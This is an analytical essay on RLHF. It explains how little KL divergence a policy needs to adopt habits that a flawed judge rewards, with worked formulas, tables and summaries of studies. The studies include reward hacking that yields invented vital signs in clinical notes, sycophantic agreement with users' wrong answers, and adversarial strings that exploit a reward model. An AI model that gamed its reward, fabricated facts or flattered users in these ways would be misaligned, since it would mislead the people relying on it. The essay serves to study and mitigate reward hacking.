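# Judge-favored features that cost little KL divergence from the reference model

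## Judges, reference models and the KL penalty

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model, called the policy, on judgments of its answers. The policy writes responses to prompts, a scoring model grades them, and an optimizer makes the high-scoring responses more likely. Because the scoring model only approximates what people want, developers commonly add a penalty for moving away from a fixed reference model, usually the one that training started from. The penalty is proportional to the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the policy's probability distribution over responses has moved from the reference model's.

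In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained a clinical counseling model against such a scorer and found that the share of replies opening with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60%. They don't report how far that run diverged from a reference model, but we can make a rough estimate. If one reply in a hundred began with "Okay" before training, this change alone would require a KL divergence of about 2 nats (the unit of KL under natural logarithms). Early RLHF experiments aimed for 6 or 10. A developer watching the logged KL could therefore see nothing odd even as most of the model's answers began to open the same way. How much does a KL penalty protect against habits like this one, which a scorer rewards and a policy can adopt with little divergence?

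### How a judge arrives at a score

A reward model learns from comparisons. People read two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one, and the developer fits a model that gives each response a number. The standard link between numbers and choices is the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(y⁺ preferred to y⁻ | x) = σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) )

Here x is the prompt, y⁺ and y⁻ are the two responses, r is the score, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns a difference in scores into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of three points gives 95%. Training adjusts r to make people's choices as probable as possible.

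The formula uses only differences between scores, so the scores have no natural zero. More importantly, the data record which response won but not why. If labelers liked warm replies, and warm replies tended to open in a particular way, fitting the scores to this data can raise them for that opening as well as for warmth.

A reward model also never fits preferences exactly. The proprietary reward model in the counseling experiment agreed with held-out preferences about 78% of the time. Some of the error comes from disagreement in the labels. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) asked people to pick the best of four texts. On such questions, the researchers agreed with one another only about 60% of the time, compared with 25% for random picks.

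An AI judge is a language model that reads a response together with written instructions and returns a grade or a verdict. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the technical report on a large open model, describes a judge for general tasks that uses a separate rubric, or set of criteria, for each prompt. Baldo and colleagues turned verdicts into numbers by having a judge model answer yes or no to a list of faults and subtracting half a point from the reward for each yes. A rubric covers only what its writer thought to include, whereas a reward model can learn preferences, good or bad, that nobody has written down. Since AI judges and reward models both give the optimizer one number per response, "judge" is a convenient word for either.

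### The penalized objective

With a judge in place, the usual training problem is to find the policy π that maximizes

E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL( π ‖ π_ref )

where the responses y come from the policy, π_ref is the reference model, and β sets the price of divergence in reward points per nat. That price means little without the scale of the reward. Ziegler and colleagues rescaled their reward model to mean 0 and variance 1 on the reference model's own samples, and a β of 0.05 under their convention is a different constraint from 0.05 under a judge whose scores run from 0 to 100.

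KL divergence for whole responses is an average of log ratios:

KL( π ‖ π_ref ) = E over y from π of [ log π(y | x) − log π_ref(y | x) ]

The probability a language model assigns to a response is the product of its token probabilities, so the log ratio for a response is the sum of the log ratios of its tokens. In practice, the trainer samples responses from the policy, computes each token's log probability under the policy and the reference model, and adds up the differences. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that the KL penalty therefore applies to each token, while the judge's score usually arrives only once, at the end of the response.

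Suppose the reference model opens 1% of its replies with "Okay", the policy opens 60% that way, and both models continue with the same probabilities after a given opening. A reply with "Okay" is 60 times more likely under the policy, so its log ratio is log 60, or 4.09. A reply without it has a log ratio of log(0.40/0.99), or −0.91. The KL divergence is the average log ratio over the policy's replies, 0.6 × 4.09 − 0.4 × 0.91, or about 2.09 nats. At β = 0.05, the penalty is about 0.1 reward points.

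The two-outcome figure is a lower bound on the full divergence, because any other changes in the replies can only raise the total. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) gives the exact split for a simplified model of training, in which the full divergence equals the two-outcome term plus the average divergence within each outcome, and none of those terms can be negative.

The KL divergence also depends on the order of the two models. Averaging over the reference model's samples in the same example would give 0.86 nats. The penalty averages over the policy's samples, so it is largest for text that the policy now writes but the reference model would rarely have written.

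For a given judge and a given β, the best possible policy has a closed form:

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp( r(x, y)/β ) / Z(x)

The optimal policy's probability for each response is the reference model's probability multiplied by exp(r/β) and divided by Z(x), which makes the probabilities sum to one. A large β keeps the policy close to the reference model, while a small β concentrates probability on the top-scoring responses, though never on one that has zero probability under the reference model. At β = 0 the reference model drops out of the objective, as *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) observes, and nothing in the objective then discourages the policy from losing what it had learned before.

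### Four methods and their reference models

Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the algorithm used in early RLHF work, samples responses from the policy and makes tokens more likely when the reward exceeds the prediction of a second network, the critic. The trainer penalizes divergence from the reference model by subtracting from the reward β times the log ratio of the policy's probability to the reference model's. PPO also limits how far each update moves the policy from a recent copy of itself, which slows drift from the starting model but doesn't measure it.

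Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) removes the critic. It samples a group of responses to each prompt, 16 in the counseling run, and credits each with its reward minus the group's average. *DeepSeek-V3.2* describes a version that puts the KL term for the reference model in the loss rather than in the reward. *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) reports that a common way of estimating KL inside the loss gives biased gradients, and that a 7-billion-parameter model trained on mathematics did better with every unbiased arrangement tested.

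Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on the preference pairs themselves, with no separate reward model. Solving the closed form above for r and putting the result into the Bradley-Terry formula makes Z(x) cancel, which leaves the loss

−log σ( β log[π(y⁺|x)/π_ref(y⁺|x)] − β log[π(y⁻|x)/π_ref(y⁻|x)] )

The reference model sits in the two denominators, and β does the work it did in the penalized objective.

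Best-of-n doesn't change the model's weights. The developer draws n responses from the reference model and keeps the one that the judge scores highest. The KL divergence depends only on n. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) uses the formula log n − (n − 1)/n, which gives 1.8 nats for n = 16, about 6 for n = 1,000 and about 10 for n = 60,000. The 2.09 nats in the "Okay" example correspond to n = 21.

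### What the penalty was for

The objective comes from optimal control theory. Researchers had applied it to music generation in 2017 and to dialogue agents in 2019 before Ziegler and colleagues, then at OpenAI, used it for RLHF of pretrained language models. They trained a version of GPT-2 to continue passages from novels in a cheerful or vividly descriptive style, and to summarize articles and Reddit posts. They included the KL term to keep the output varied and to hold the policy near the kind of text the reward model was trained on, where its scores are most likely to be reliable. In the style tasks, the term also kept the text coherent, which was necessary because the labelers judged only style.

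The KL penalty kept the text readable, while the reward determined its content. Without the penalty, a policy trained to score well on a sentiment classifier wrote strings of repeated words and stray adverbs. When a bug reversed the signs of both the reward and the KL term, the model still wrote fluently, but it learned to produce the sexually explicit text that labelers had been told to rate lowest.

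The same researchers found that runs with equal β could end at quite different divergences. For some experiments they therefore fixed a target KL and let β chase it:

e = clip( (KL − target)/target, −0.2, 0.2 ), then β ← β · (1 + 0.1·e)

β increases when divergence exceeds the target, which pulls the policy back toward the reference model, and decreases when divergence is below the target. Clipping limits each change in β to 2%. The targets were 6 nats for descriptive text and 10 nats for positive sentiment. With continuations of 24 tokens, these are 0.25 and about 0.42 nats per token.

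The summarization experiments used a fixed KL coefficient β, set to 0.1 for news articles and 0.03 for Reddit posts. The policies trained on 60,000 labels copied whole sentences from the source 98% of the time on news and 71% on Reddit. Copying made the summaries more accurate, so it was not purely an exploit, but the researchers suspected that labelers were also using it as a quick check. The KL penalty for copying was the same whether labelers favored it for its accuracy or because it was easy to check.

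### Small β, or none

The adaptive controller has largely gone out of use. In *Regularization in RL, Why RL Generalizes, and Why SFT Forgets*, a lecture from his course on post-training, Lambert describes a return to a small constant β and says that many recipes for reasoning models have no KL term. Those recipes mostly use verifiable rewards, where a program checks a mathematical answer or runs tests on code, and these are much harder to exploit than a learned score.

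Several recent models were trained with a weak KL penalty or none for some or all of training. *AGPO* (2026) compares penalty coefficients (β) of 0, 0.0005 and 0.001 for a model trained on mathematics. Accuracy on the MATH benchmark falls from 77.2% to 76.8% to 76.3% as β increases, and the recipe keeps β at 0, even though performance declined noticeably in very long runs without the penalty. *Every Step Evolves* (2025), which trains a trillion-parameter model, lists a KL coefficient of 0.0 for both its reasoning and general training stages. *DeepSeek-V3.2* varies the penalty by domain and reports that mathematics can do better with a weak one or none.

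Papers that keep the KL penalty often use it for a different purpose than Ziegler and colleagues intended. *ReToolSQL* (2026), on models that write database queries, starts β at 0.005, cuts it to 0.001 after 40 steps and removes it after 80, to stop the policy from settling too early on a narrow range of outputs. *PAIR* (2026), which trains agents on a learned reward, keeps β at 0.01 because a run without the penalty oscillated more and reached a single short-lived peak. Neither result is much evidence about whether such a small penalty restrains a habit that the judge favors.

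Some training methods also update the reference model. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes resets, in which the current policy periodically becomes the new reference, and finds that they work better than either a fixed or a declining β. After a reset, the KL penalty measures only how far the policy has moved since then, so keeping a behavior it learned earlier adds no penalty.

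### Penalty, stopping rule, gauge

KL divergence can serve three purposes in a training run, and evidence about one does not settle the others.

When KL divergence is used as a penalty, it changes what the policy learns, since every update trades reward against divergence. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) raises the penalty coefficient β step by step on a one-billion-parameter summarizer. The policy stays closer to the reference model as β rises, but the penalty limits only how far the policy moves, not the direction.

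A developer could use KL as a stopping rule, to decide when to end training or which checkpoint to keep. The case for this rests on an experiment by Gao and colleagues, who used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judgment, trained smaller reward models on its choices, and optimized policies against the smaller ones. As KL divergence increased, the gold score rose and then fell. For reinforcement learning, the score followed d(a − b·log d), where d is the square root of the KL divergence and a and b are fitted constants, so it peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1). Adding an explicit KL penalty did not improve the gold score at a given KL and acted much like stopping early, although the researchers warn that this result may depend on their settings. A developer without a gold model does not know where the peak lies. The researchers also doubt that the curve holds near zero, where its slope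 becomes infinite, so it is a poor guide to a change that adds only a nat or two of KL.

Measuring KL without penalizing it doesn't affect training. Lambert explains in *Over Optimization* that researchers follow the KL curve to compare runs, and that a very large value can point to a bug or a broken model. They log KL even when the penalty coefficient β is zero. Gao and colleagues used KL as a measure within a single method but advised against using it to compare methods, partly because PPO reaches a much higher KL than best-of-n for the same gain. They added that a very small, well-chosen change to a policy could alter its behavior substantially while increasing KL only slightly.

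## How much KL a feature costs

The KL divergence needed to make a feature more common depends mainly on its base rate p, the share of the reference model's responses that already have it. Raising the rate to q requires a minimum KL divergence, and the policy that achieves this minimum is easy to construct.

### The cheapest way to raise a rate

Some features, such as a markdown header, are either present in a response or absent. If the reference model includes a header with probability p for a given prompt, that probability can be changed to q by multiplying the probability of every response with a header by q/p and the probability of every other response by (1 − q)/(1 − p). Relative probabilities within each group stay the same, so if one response with a header was twice as likely as another, it still is.

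The log ratios that KL divergence averages now take only two values. They are ln(q/p) for a share q of the policy's responses and ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)) for the rest, so

KL = q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))

The "Okay" estimate used this formula, and no policy can reach q with a smaller KL divergence. This follows from the data-processing inequality, which says that discarding information about samples cannot make two distributions easier to tell apart. *Fano's inequality for random variables* (Gerchinovitz, Ménard and Stoltz, 2017) states this inequality. Suppose an observer records only whether each response has a header. Each record is like a coin flip that lands heads with probability q under the policy and p under the reference model. The formula gives the divergence between these two coins, so the divergence between full responses must be at least that large. *Catastrophic Goodhart*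 (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) uses the same reweighting in a proof, with high-scoring responses as the favored group.

| Base rate p | New rate q | Least KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 100% | 3.00 |
| 5% | 60% | 1.14 |
| 1% | 60% | 2.09 |
| 30% | 90% | 0.79 |
| 30% | 100% | 1.20 |

When q is 1, the second term vanishes and the KL divergence is ln(1/p). *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reaches this result with a sampling scheme that draws responses from the reference model until one passes a test. If a share p of responses pass, the scheme needs 1/p draws on average and its output diverges from the reference model by ln(1/p). This divergence doesn't depend on response length. If 5% of the reference model's replies contain a header, including it in every reply takes 20 draws per reply on average and produces a divergence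 of about 3 nats, whether the replies run to 20 tokens or 2,000.

The first part of a rise is much cheaper than the last. Doubling a 5% feature to 10% costs only 0.02 nats. Getting from 5% to 60% costs 1.14, and the remaining 40 points cost another 1.85. The slope of the formula in q is the difference in log odds,

ln(q/(1 − q)) − ln(p/(1 − p))

which is zero at q = p and grows without limit as q approaches 1. A policy that trades reward against KL will therefore tend to stop a little short of using the feature every time.

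A rough estimate of the base rate p is often good enough, because the KL divergence a feature adds is logarithmic in p. A tenfold error in p changes ln(1/p) by 2.3 nats. For very rare features, though, even a rough estimate can be hard to get. A developer who finds no example in 1,000 reference samples can conclude only that p is probably below 0.3%, so using the feature in every response would probably add more than 5.8 nats.

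In practice, developers count features over many prompts. Gerchinovitz and colleagues also prove that averaging the rates first never raises the two-outcome figure, so pooled counts still give a valid lower bound. Suppose half the prompts have a base rate of 2% and half have 18%, and training brings both to 50%. The pooled rates, 10% before training and 50% after, give 0.51 nats, while averaging the figures for the two kinds of prompt gives 0.77. A pooled estimate may be well below the true KL divergence if a feature is common for some prompts and rare for others.

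A harmful change may need little KL. In *How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026), a 4-billion-parameter model wrote clinical notes from transcripts of doctors' appointments, and an AI judge graded the notes for completeness. The judge's rubric rewarded documented vital signs, and notes with invented ones scored well. The researchers had another model revise the rubric using eight labeled notes from the untrained model, then trained the note-writing model with DPO. The share of notes with three or more invented vital signs rose from 1.6% to 19.8%. By the formula, that change alone requires only 0.33 nats.

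When features are independent in the reference model, the KL needed to make each one more frequent adds up. Raising five such features from 30% to 90% takes 4 nats, which is below the smaller of the two KL targets that Ziegler and colleagues set. Features that tend to occur together can take less KL than the sum of their separate amounts, since a policy that writes more headers may write more bullet lists as a result.

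### A limit that ignores the base rate

Pinsker's inequality gives a simpler bound. Whatever the feature and whatever its base rate,

q − p ≤ √(KL/2)

At a KL divergence of 0.02 nats from the reference model, no feature can become more than 10 percentage points more common. The limit is 50 points at 0.5 nats and 100 points at 2 nats, where it no longer restricts any feature.

The textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) presents Pinsker's inequality as a relaxation of the exact two-outcome formula, and notes that the exact version is much tighter when probabilities are small. The table shows this. For a rise from 30% to 90%, Pinsker's lower bound on the KL divergence is 0.72 nats, close to the exact value of 0.79. For a rise from 5% to 60%, the bound is 0.61 nats, about half the exact value.

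Other limits do better at higher KL. *On $f$-Divergences* (2018) compares Pinsker with the Bretagnolle-Huber inequality, which caps the rise at √(1 − e^(−KL)) and is the tighter of the two above about 1.6 nats. It never quite reaches 100 points, but at 6 nats it allows 99.9. A developer who knows the base rate can use a sharper bound from Gerchinovitz and colleagues:

q ≤ (KL + ln 2)/ln(1/p)

For a 1% feature and 2 nats, this gives a maximum of 58.5%. The exact answer is 58.1%.

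Pinsker's inequality also limits how much a judge's average error can grow during training. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) applies it to the gap between a judge's score and the true value of a response. If that gap varies over a range of width M, its average can change by at most M√(KL/2). If the judge's only mistake is to add Δ points for a feature, M is Δ and the bound reduces to the earlier limit on q − p.

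KL divergence limits this error but does not predict it, and a policy farther from the reference can exploit the judge less than a closer one. Wahi gives an example with three outputs that are equally likely under the reference, one of which the judge overrates. A policy 0.28 nats from the reference lowers the overrated output's probability from 33% to 15%, while another only 0.013 nats away raises it to 40%. KL divergence also limits real improvement. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) shows that for any bounded reward, the average gain over the reference model is limited by the square root of the divergence.

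### What the penalized objective favors

So far we have taken q as given. To find the rate at which a KL-penalized policy would produce the feature, we split the judge's score into a bonus Δ, added whenever the feature is present, and a remainder s(y) for everything else.

The best policy, as before, multiplies each reference probability by exp(r/β) and rescales. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives this by setting the derivative of the penalized objective to zero, with a Lagrange multiplier to keep the probabilities summing to one. A response with the feature thus gets an extra factor of exp(Δ/β). Suppose also that s is independent of the feature under the reference model, so that responses with headers are neither better nor worse in other respects. The factors exp(s/β) then have the same average in both groups and cancel when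 one total is divided by the other, leaving

q/(1 − q) = exp(Δ/β) · p/(1 − p)

Optimization multiplies the feature's odds by exp(Δ/β), so even a small bonus Δ can have a large effect when β is small. A feature that starts at rate p appears in more than half of all responses once Δ exceeds β ln((1 − p)/p). At β = 0.05, with scores scaled to a standard deviation of 1, a feature that starts at 5% needs a bonus of only 0.15 points to reach half. At the same β and scale, the "Okay" opener in the counseling run would need a bonus of about 0.25 points (Δ/β of about 5) to go from an assumed 1% to 60%.

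Dandapanthula and colleagues use a version of this formula to study rare outputs that a judge overrates. (Their β is the inverse of the one here, so a larger value means stronger optimization.) In their model, the judge scores good outputs correctly and bad ones too high by a fixed amount. When bad outputs are rare, the judge looks accurate on samples from the reference model, because its average squared error is proportional to their base rate. Strong enough optimization still makes bad outputs the majority.

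They also tested the effect on a real model's probabilities. A 27-billion-parameter model answered trivia questions after a user had expressed belief in a wrong answer. The researchers allowed only two outputs, the correct answer and the user's, so they could compute the optimal policy exactly instead of training toward it. The judge was the same model, prompted to reward agreement with the user. At a β of 0.25 in the notation used here, the error rate rose from 3.1% to 37.7%. The pooled rates imply a KL divergence of at least 0.67 nats. The higher rate is that of the policy that maximizes the penalized objective, so an unstable optimizer or a noisy estimate of the penalty can't explain it.

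The formula assumes that the feature is independent of the rest of the score, which is a strong assumption. Suppose instead that the judge scores responses with the feature 0.2 points lower on everything else, with the same normal spread as other responses. The exponent becomes (Δ − 0.2)/β, so the feature becomes more common only if its bonus Δ exceeds 0.2 points. If the judge doesn't detect the accompanying harm, it deducts nothing and the exponent stays Δ/β.

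### Quality and a feature side by side

The following example shows how much of a policy's KL comes from real improvement and how much from a favored feature. Quality is normally distributed with standard deviation 1 under the reference model, and the judge measures it perfectly. The judge also adds Δ = 1 for a feature that has a base rate of 30% and is independent of quality. β is 0.5.

Multiplying a normal density by exp(s/β) shifts its mean by 1/β without changing its spread. Average quality therefore rises by 2 points. A shift of m standard deviations adds m²/2 nats to the KL divergence, so the shift in quality adds 2 nats.

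The feature's odds start at 0.3/0.7, or 0.43. Multiplying them by exp(2), about 7.4, gives odds of 3.17, or a rate of 76%. The two-outcome formula gives a KL divergence of 0.45 nats for this change. Because quality and the feature are independent, their KL divergences add up to 2.45 nats.

The feature adds only 0.45 nats of KL divergence, but it raises the average score by only 0.46 points, compared with 2 points from quality. The gain per nat is nearly the same, at 1.02 points for the feature and 1 point for quality.

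At the margin, a small gain in quality and a small gain from the feature each add 2 nats of KL per point. For the feature, this is because the log odds of 76% and 30% differ by 2 and each unit of q is worth one point. An extra nat therefore raises the score by β = 0.5 points in either case. If one gave more points per nat, the policy could shift KL to it from the other and raise its score without increasing the penalty.

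KL divergence alone therefore doesn't explain why a policy would prefer the feature to better answers. A small KL increase explains why the penalty fails to stop the habit, but not why training would pick it up first. That also depends on how large the bonus is and how easily the optimizer finds the feature. Wahi similarly distinguishes the policies that a constraint permits from those that a particular search is likely to discover.

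Whether the feature displaces quality depends on how the developer sets the constraint. At a fixed β, quality rises by 2 points with or without the bonus. With a fixed KL budget of 2.45 nats, a policy that ignored the feature could raise quality by 2.21 points, so users lose about 0.21 points of quality when the policy adopts the feature. The judge would still score the policy with the feature higher, 2.46 points to 2.21.

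Changing β in this example shows how the split develops:

| β | KL for quality (nats) | KL for the feature (nats) | Feature's new rate | Feature's share of total KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.125 | 0.029 | 41% | 19% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.12 | 54% | 20% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.45 | 76% | 18% |
| 0.25 | 8 | 1.00 | 96% | 11% |
| 0.1 | 50 | 1.20 | over 99.9% | 2% |

The feature can add at most ln(1/0.3), or 1.20 nats, because a policy can't use it in more than 100% of its responses. Quality has no such limit here because it follows a normal distribution, which has no maximum. The 50 nats in the last row is not a realistic figure, since real answers to a prompt have limited quality and training runs usually stop long before the optimum. Still, the feature is close to saturation while plenty of KL remains for other changes.

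### The split under weak optimization

At the weak end of the table, the feature's share settles near a value that depends only on variances. *Trust Region Q Adjoint Matching* (2026) proves the result needed. Write η for 1/β, the strength of optimization. As η increases, the KL divergence of the optimal policy grows at the rate

dKL/dη = η · Var(r)

where Var(r) is the variance of the reward under the current policy. When optimization is weak, the policy is still close to the reference model and the variance has hardly changed. Integrating from zero gives

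KL ≈ Var(r)/(2β²)

with the variance now taken under the reference model. Variances of independent components add, so the KL divides among them in proportion to variance. A feature with bonus Δ and base rate p contributes Δ²p(1 − p).

In the example, quality has a variance of 1 and the feature has a variance of 0.3 × 0.7, or 0.21, so the feature's share of the KL should be 0.21/1.21, about 17%. The actual share is 19% at β = 2 and gets closer to 17% as β increases.

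Halving the bonus cuts the feature's variance to a quarter. The variance also depends on the base rate p through the factor p(1 − p), which is largest at 50% and nearly proportional to p for rare features. With Δ = 1 and a base rate of 1%, the feature accounts for only about 1% of the KL at first, and its rate rises only to 2.7% at β = 1. But its odds keep multiplying as β falls, and by β = 0.2 it appears in 60% of responses. A rare feature that looks unimportant early in training, both in the KL and in a sample of outputs, may still have a bonus large enough to make it appear in most responses later.

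Variance also determines how far the optimal policy for a flawed judge is from the optimal policy for a perfect one. *Reward Tilting via Semantic Noising* (2026) expresses the KL divergence between the optimal policies for two rewards as a weighted average of the variance of the difference between the rewards. In the example, the policies optimal for quality alone and for quality plus the bonus differ by 0.45 nats because of the feature. When the rewards are normally distributed and the judge's error has a tenth of the variance of true quality, the judge's optimal policy is a tenth as far from the ideal policy as the reference model is. Even that smaller divergence could all be due to a single visible habit.

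### Best-of-n

Best-of-n selection provides a concrete check on how much KL divergence a favored feature requires, because the feature's rate follows directly from the number of draws. Gao and colleagues used the formula ln n − (n − 1)/n for the KL divergence of best-of-n, but Beirami and colleagues prove that this is an upper bound and give a simple case where it is far off. With two equally likely outputs, the true divergence cannot exceed ln 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula's value grows without limit as n increases. The formula is accurate when the reference model has so many possible responses that drawing the same one twice is unlikely, as with long answers, and less accurate for prompts such as "What is the capital of France?", where repeats are likely.

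For n = 16, the bound is 1.84 nats. Suppose a feature has a base rate of 5% and the judge always ranks a response with it above one without. The selected response lacks the feature only if all 16 draws do, which happens with probability 0.95¹⁶, or 44%, so the feature appears in 56% of outputs. The two-outcome formula gives a divergence of 1.01 nats for a rise from 5% to 56%. Selecting responses on other grounds can add at most 0.82 nats. If the judge ranked responses only by this feature and broke ties at random, the total divergence would be 1.01 nats.

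Rarer features need more draws. If the judge always picks a draw with the feature when there is one, a feature with a base rate of 0.1% appears in only 1.6% of outputs at n = 16. At n = 1,000, it appears in 63% of outputs, and the total KL is at most 5.9 nats.

Wahi calculates how this affects quality in a made-up case with five possible outputs. The judge overrates two poor ones, which have base rates of 3.5% and 0.5%. As n increases, average quality on a scale from 0 to 1 rises from 0.31 to a peak of 0.68 at n = 8, because the judge is mostly right about the common outputs. It then drops toward 0.10 as the rarest output is selected more often. If the judge's largest error instead concerns a poor output that already makes up half of the samples, quality falls from the second draw onward, so selecting an exploit that is common under the reference model takes few samples and little KL.

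### Text the reference model would almost never write

By the same formula, some exploits require a prohibitively large KL divergence. In a paper mainly about extreme errors in reward models, Kwa and colleagues searched for token strings that would score as highly as possible with Starling 7B-alpha, an open reward model. They adjusted tokens directly, using a method designed to find text that breaks a model's safety training, so the strings did not have to be plausible language model output.

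The best string scored about 2.6 points above the average for Llama 2-chat, the reference language model. But its log probability under that model was about −1,340, so a policy that always wrote it would have a KL divergence of about 1,340 nats.

Using the string only occasionally doesn't help much. For a share α that is small but still far above the base rate, the two-outcome formula is approximately α ln(α/p). At α = 1%, the cost is

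0.01 × (ln 0.01 + 1,339.7) ≈ 13.35 nats

and the average score rises by only 0.026 points. The same 13.35 nats would be enough to put a feature with a base rate of one in 630,000 into every response.

At β = 0.05, always writing the string gains 2.6 points but incurs a KL penalty of 67 points. If the reference model puts a header in 5% of its replies, the penalty for putting one in every reply is 0.15 points.

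## Where in a response the KL is spent

A language model writes a response one token at a time, and the KL divergence of the whole response divides in the same way. The chain rule for KL divergence says

KL( π ‖ π_ref ) = Σ over t of E over y_<t from π of [ KL( π(· | x, y_<t) ‖ π_ref(· | x, y_<t) ) ]

Here y_<t is the text before position t, and the KL inside the brackets compares the two models' next-token predictions after that text. The rule follows because the token log ratios add up to the log ratio of the response, and averaging the log ratio at position t over the policy's possible next tokens gives the KL at that position.

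The policy generates the text before each position, so a disagreement between the models adds nothing if it arises only after text that the policy never writes. Both models continue from the same text, so a position adds KL only if training has changed the policy's prediction there. If training changes only the prediction of the first token, every later term is zero, even if the new first token leads to a very different reply.

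### Four features, token by token

In the "Okay" example, the opener's rate rose from 1% to 60%, and all 2.09 nats of KL come from the first token. Suppose that 80% of the reference model's replies that begin with "Okay" include a list of suggestions, compared with 20% of its other replies. The change of opener then raises the share of replies with a list from about 21% to 56%. The extra lists add no KL, because the policy continues from each opener exactly as the reference model would. "Okay" is a high-leverage token, meaning that its choice changes much of the later text or the judge's score. The judge's score may even depend on the lists and not on the opener.

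The KL divergence from a longer opener is the sum of the contributions from its tokens. If the reference model begins 2% of its replies with "Great" and follows "Great" with "question" half the time, always opening with "Great question" adds ln 50 (3.91 nats) at the first word and ln 2 (0.69 nats) at the second. The total is ln 100 because the phrase opens 1% of the reference model's replies.

A first markdown header can come in several places. Suppose 2% of the reference model's replies open with a header and another 3% have their first header further down. A policy that opens every reply with a header needs 3.91 nats, all at the first token. The cheapest policy with a header somewhere in every reply needs only 3.00. It opens with a header 40% of the time, which takes 0.90 nats, and the other 2.09 nats fall at later points where a header could begin. (This split assumes that the other opening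 tokens give no hint of whether a header will follow.)

An emoji at the end of a reply can't affect any later text. If the reference model ends 3% of its replies with an emoji, ending every reply with one adds 3.51 nats of KL at the point where the reference model would usually have stopped. The emoji can still be a high-leverage token because the judge scores the finished response.

A confident phrase adds KL only in replies where it could occur. Suppose the reference model writes "definitely" before 10% of its factual claims, the policy does so before 70%, and half of all replies contain one such claim. The change adds 1.03 nats at each claim, or 0.52 nats per reply on average. The text after "definitely" may also have fewer caveats and alternatives, but this adds no further KL if the policy continues from "definitely" as the reference model would.

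### When repetition adds to the cost

An opener occurs once per response, but headers, emoji and stock phrases can recur. Whether each recurrence adds KL depends on how likely the reference model is to repeat the feature after it first appears.

Suppose each reply has six sections, and any section can start with a header. The reference model puts a header on the first section 5% of the time, while the policy always puts one on all six. The first header adds ln(1/0.05) = 3.00 nats to the KL divergence. Each of the other five adds ln(1/c) nats, where c is the reference model's probability of adding a header when every earlier section has one.

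| Reference model's chance of continuing with headers (c) | KL for six headers in every reply (nats) |
|---|---|
| 5% | 18.0 |
| 50% | 6.5 |
| 90% | 3.5 |
| 100% | 3.0 |

In the first row, the reference model's probability of using a header doesn't depend on earlier headers, so each of the policy's six headers adds the same amount of KL. In the last row, the reference model uses headers throughout a reply or not at all, so only the first header adds KL. Formatting is probably closer to the lower rows, since a document that begins with headers usually continues with them. A stock phrase may be different. If the reference model rarely uses the same phrase twice in a reply, the second use adds more KL than the first.

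A policy can produce a heavily formatted page with little more KL than a single header requires, because the KL is concentrated at the choice to start formatting. An average over all tokens would hide this concentration.

### Few positions, many of them stylistic

Several studies have looked for the tokens that training changes. *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023) compared Llama-2-7b-chat with the pretrained "base" model it came from. The chat model answered 1,000 queries, always choosing its most probable token. The researchers then gave each partial answer to the base model and recorded how highly it ranked the token the chat model had chosen next.

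The chosen token was the base model's first choice at 77.7% of positions and among its top three at 92.2%. The remaining positions, which the researchers called shifted, made up roughly 5% to 8% of the text for this pair and for two others whose second model had learned only from example answers (supervised fine-tuning). Many shifted tokens reflected style or caution, such as "Thank", "However", "Here" and "cannot". Words that carried an answer's facts were mostly at positions where the two models agreed. The KL between the models' predictions also fell as the response went on.

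A response can have few shifted positions and still have a large KL. A token outside the base model's top three has a probability of at most 25%, so a chat model that always chooses it adds at least ln 4, or 1.39 nats, at that position. If 5% of the positions in a 300-token answer were like this, they would add about 21 nats, twice the larger of Ziegler and colleagues' targets. Unshifted positions can add KL too. If the base model gives its favorite token a probability of 50% and the chat model gives the same token 95%, the token's rank stays the same but the position adds at least 0.49 nats.

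The shifts tend to fall where the base model was unsure. *NUDGING* (Fei, Razeghi and Singh, 2024) studied larger pairs, built on Llama-2-70b, Gemma-2-27b and OLMo-7b, with 200 questions from each of three benchmarks. The base model gave its top token a probability below 50% at only 11% of positions, but these included over 80% of the shifted ones. A change at such a position usually adds little KL. If the base model gives an alternative token a probability of 20%, always choosing it adds 1.6 nats, whereas replacing a token that has a probability of 99% adds at least 4.6.

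The same researchers tested how much these positions matter. They let a base model write until its top probability fell below a threshold, had a much smaller chat model supply the next word, and then let the base model continue. The small model wrote about 10% of the output. In one arithmetic example, it contributed "Sure, I'd" and later "So, let's". The base model then worked through the problem step by step and reached the correct answer.

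On a task of joining the last letters of words, Gemma-2-27b alone solved 6.7% of the problems and the 2-billion-parameter chat model solved 4.7%. Together, with no change to either model's weights, they solved 86.0%, slightly more than the 27-billion-parameter chat model's 82.0%. The small model could insert any word, including part of an answer, but its own low score suggests that it mainly steered the larger one.

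Refusals give a simpler demonstration. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024), Qi, Panda and colleagues tested models on 330 harmful requests. Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its replies with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The base model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests when it wrote the whole reply itself. That rate fell to 14.4% when the researchers started its replies with "I apologize", and to 2.1% when they started them with "I apologize, but I cannot". The base model could already continue a refusal, so a policy that learned only to begin one would appear much safer.

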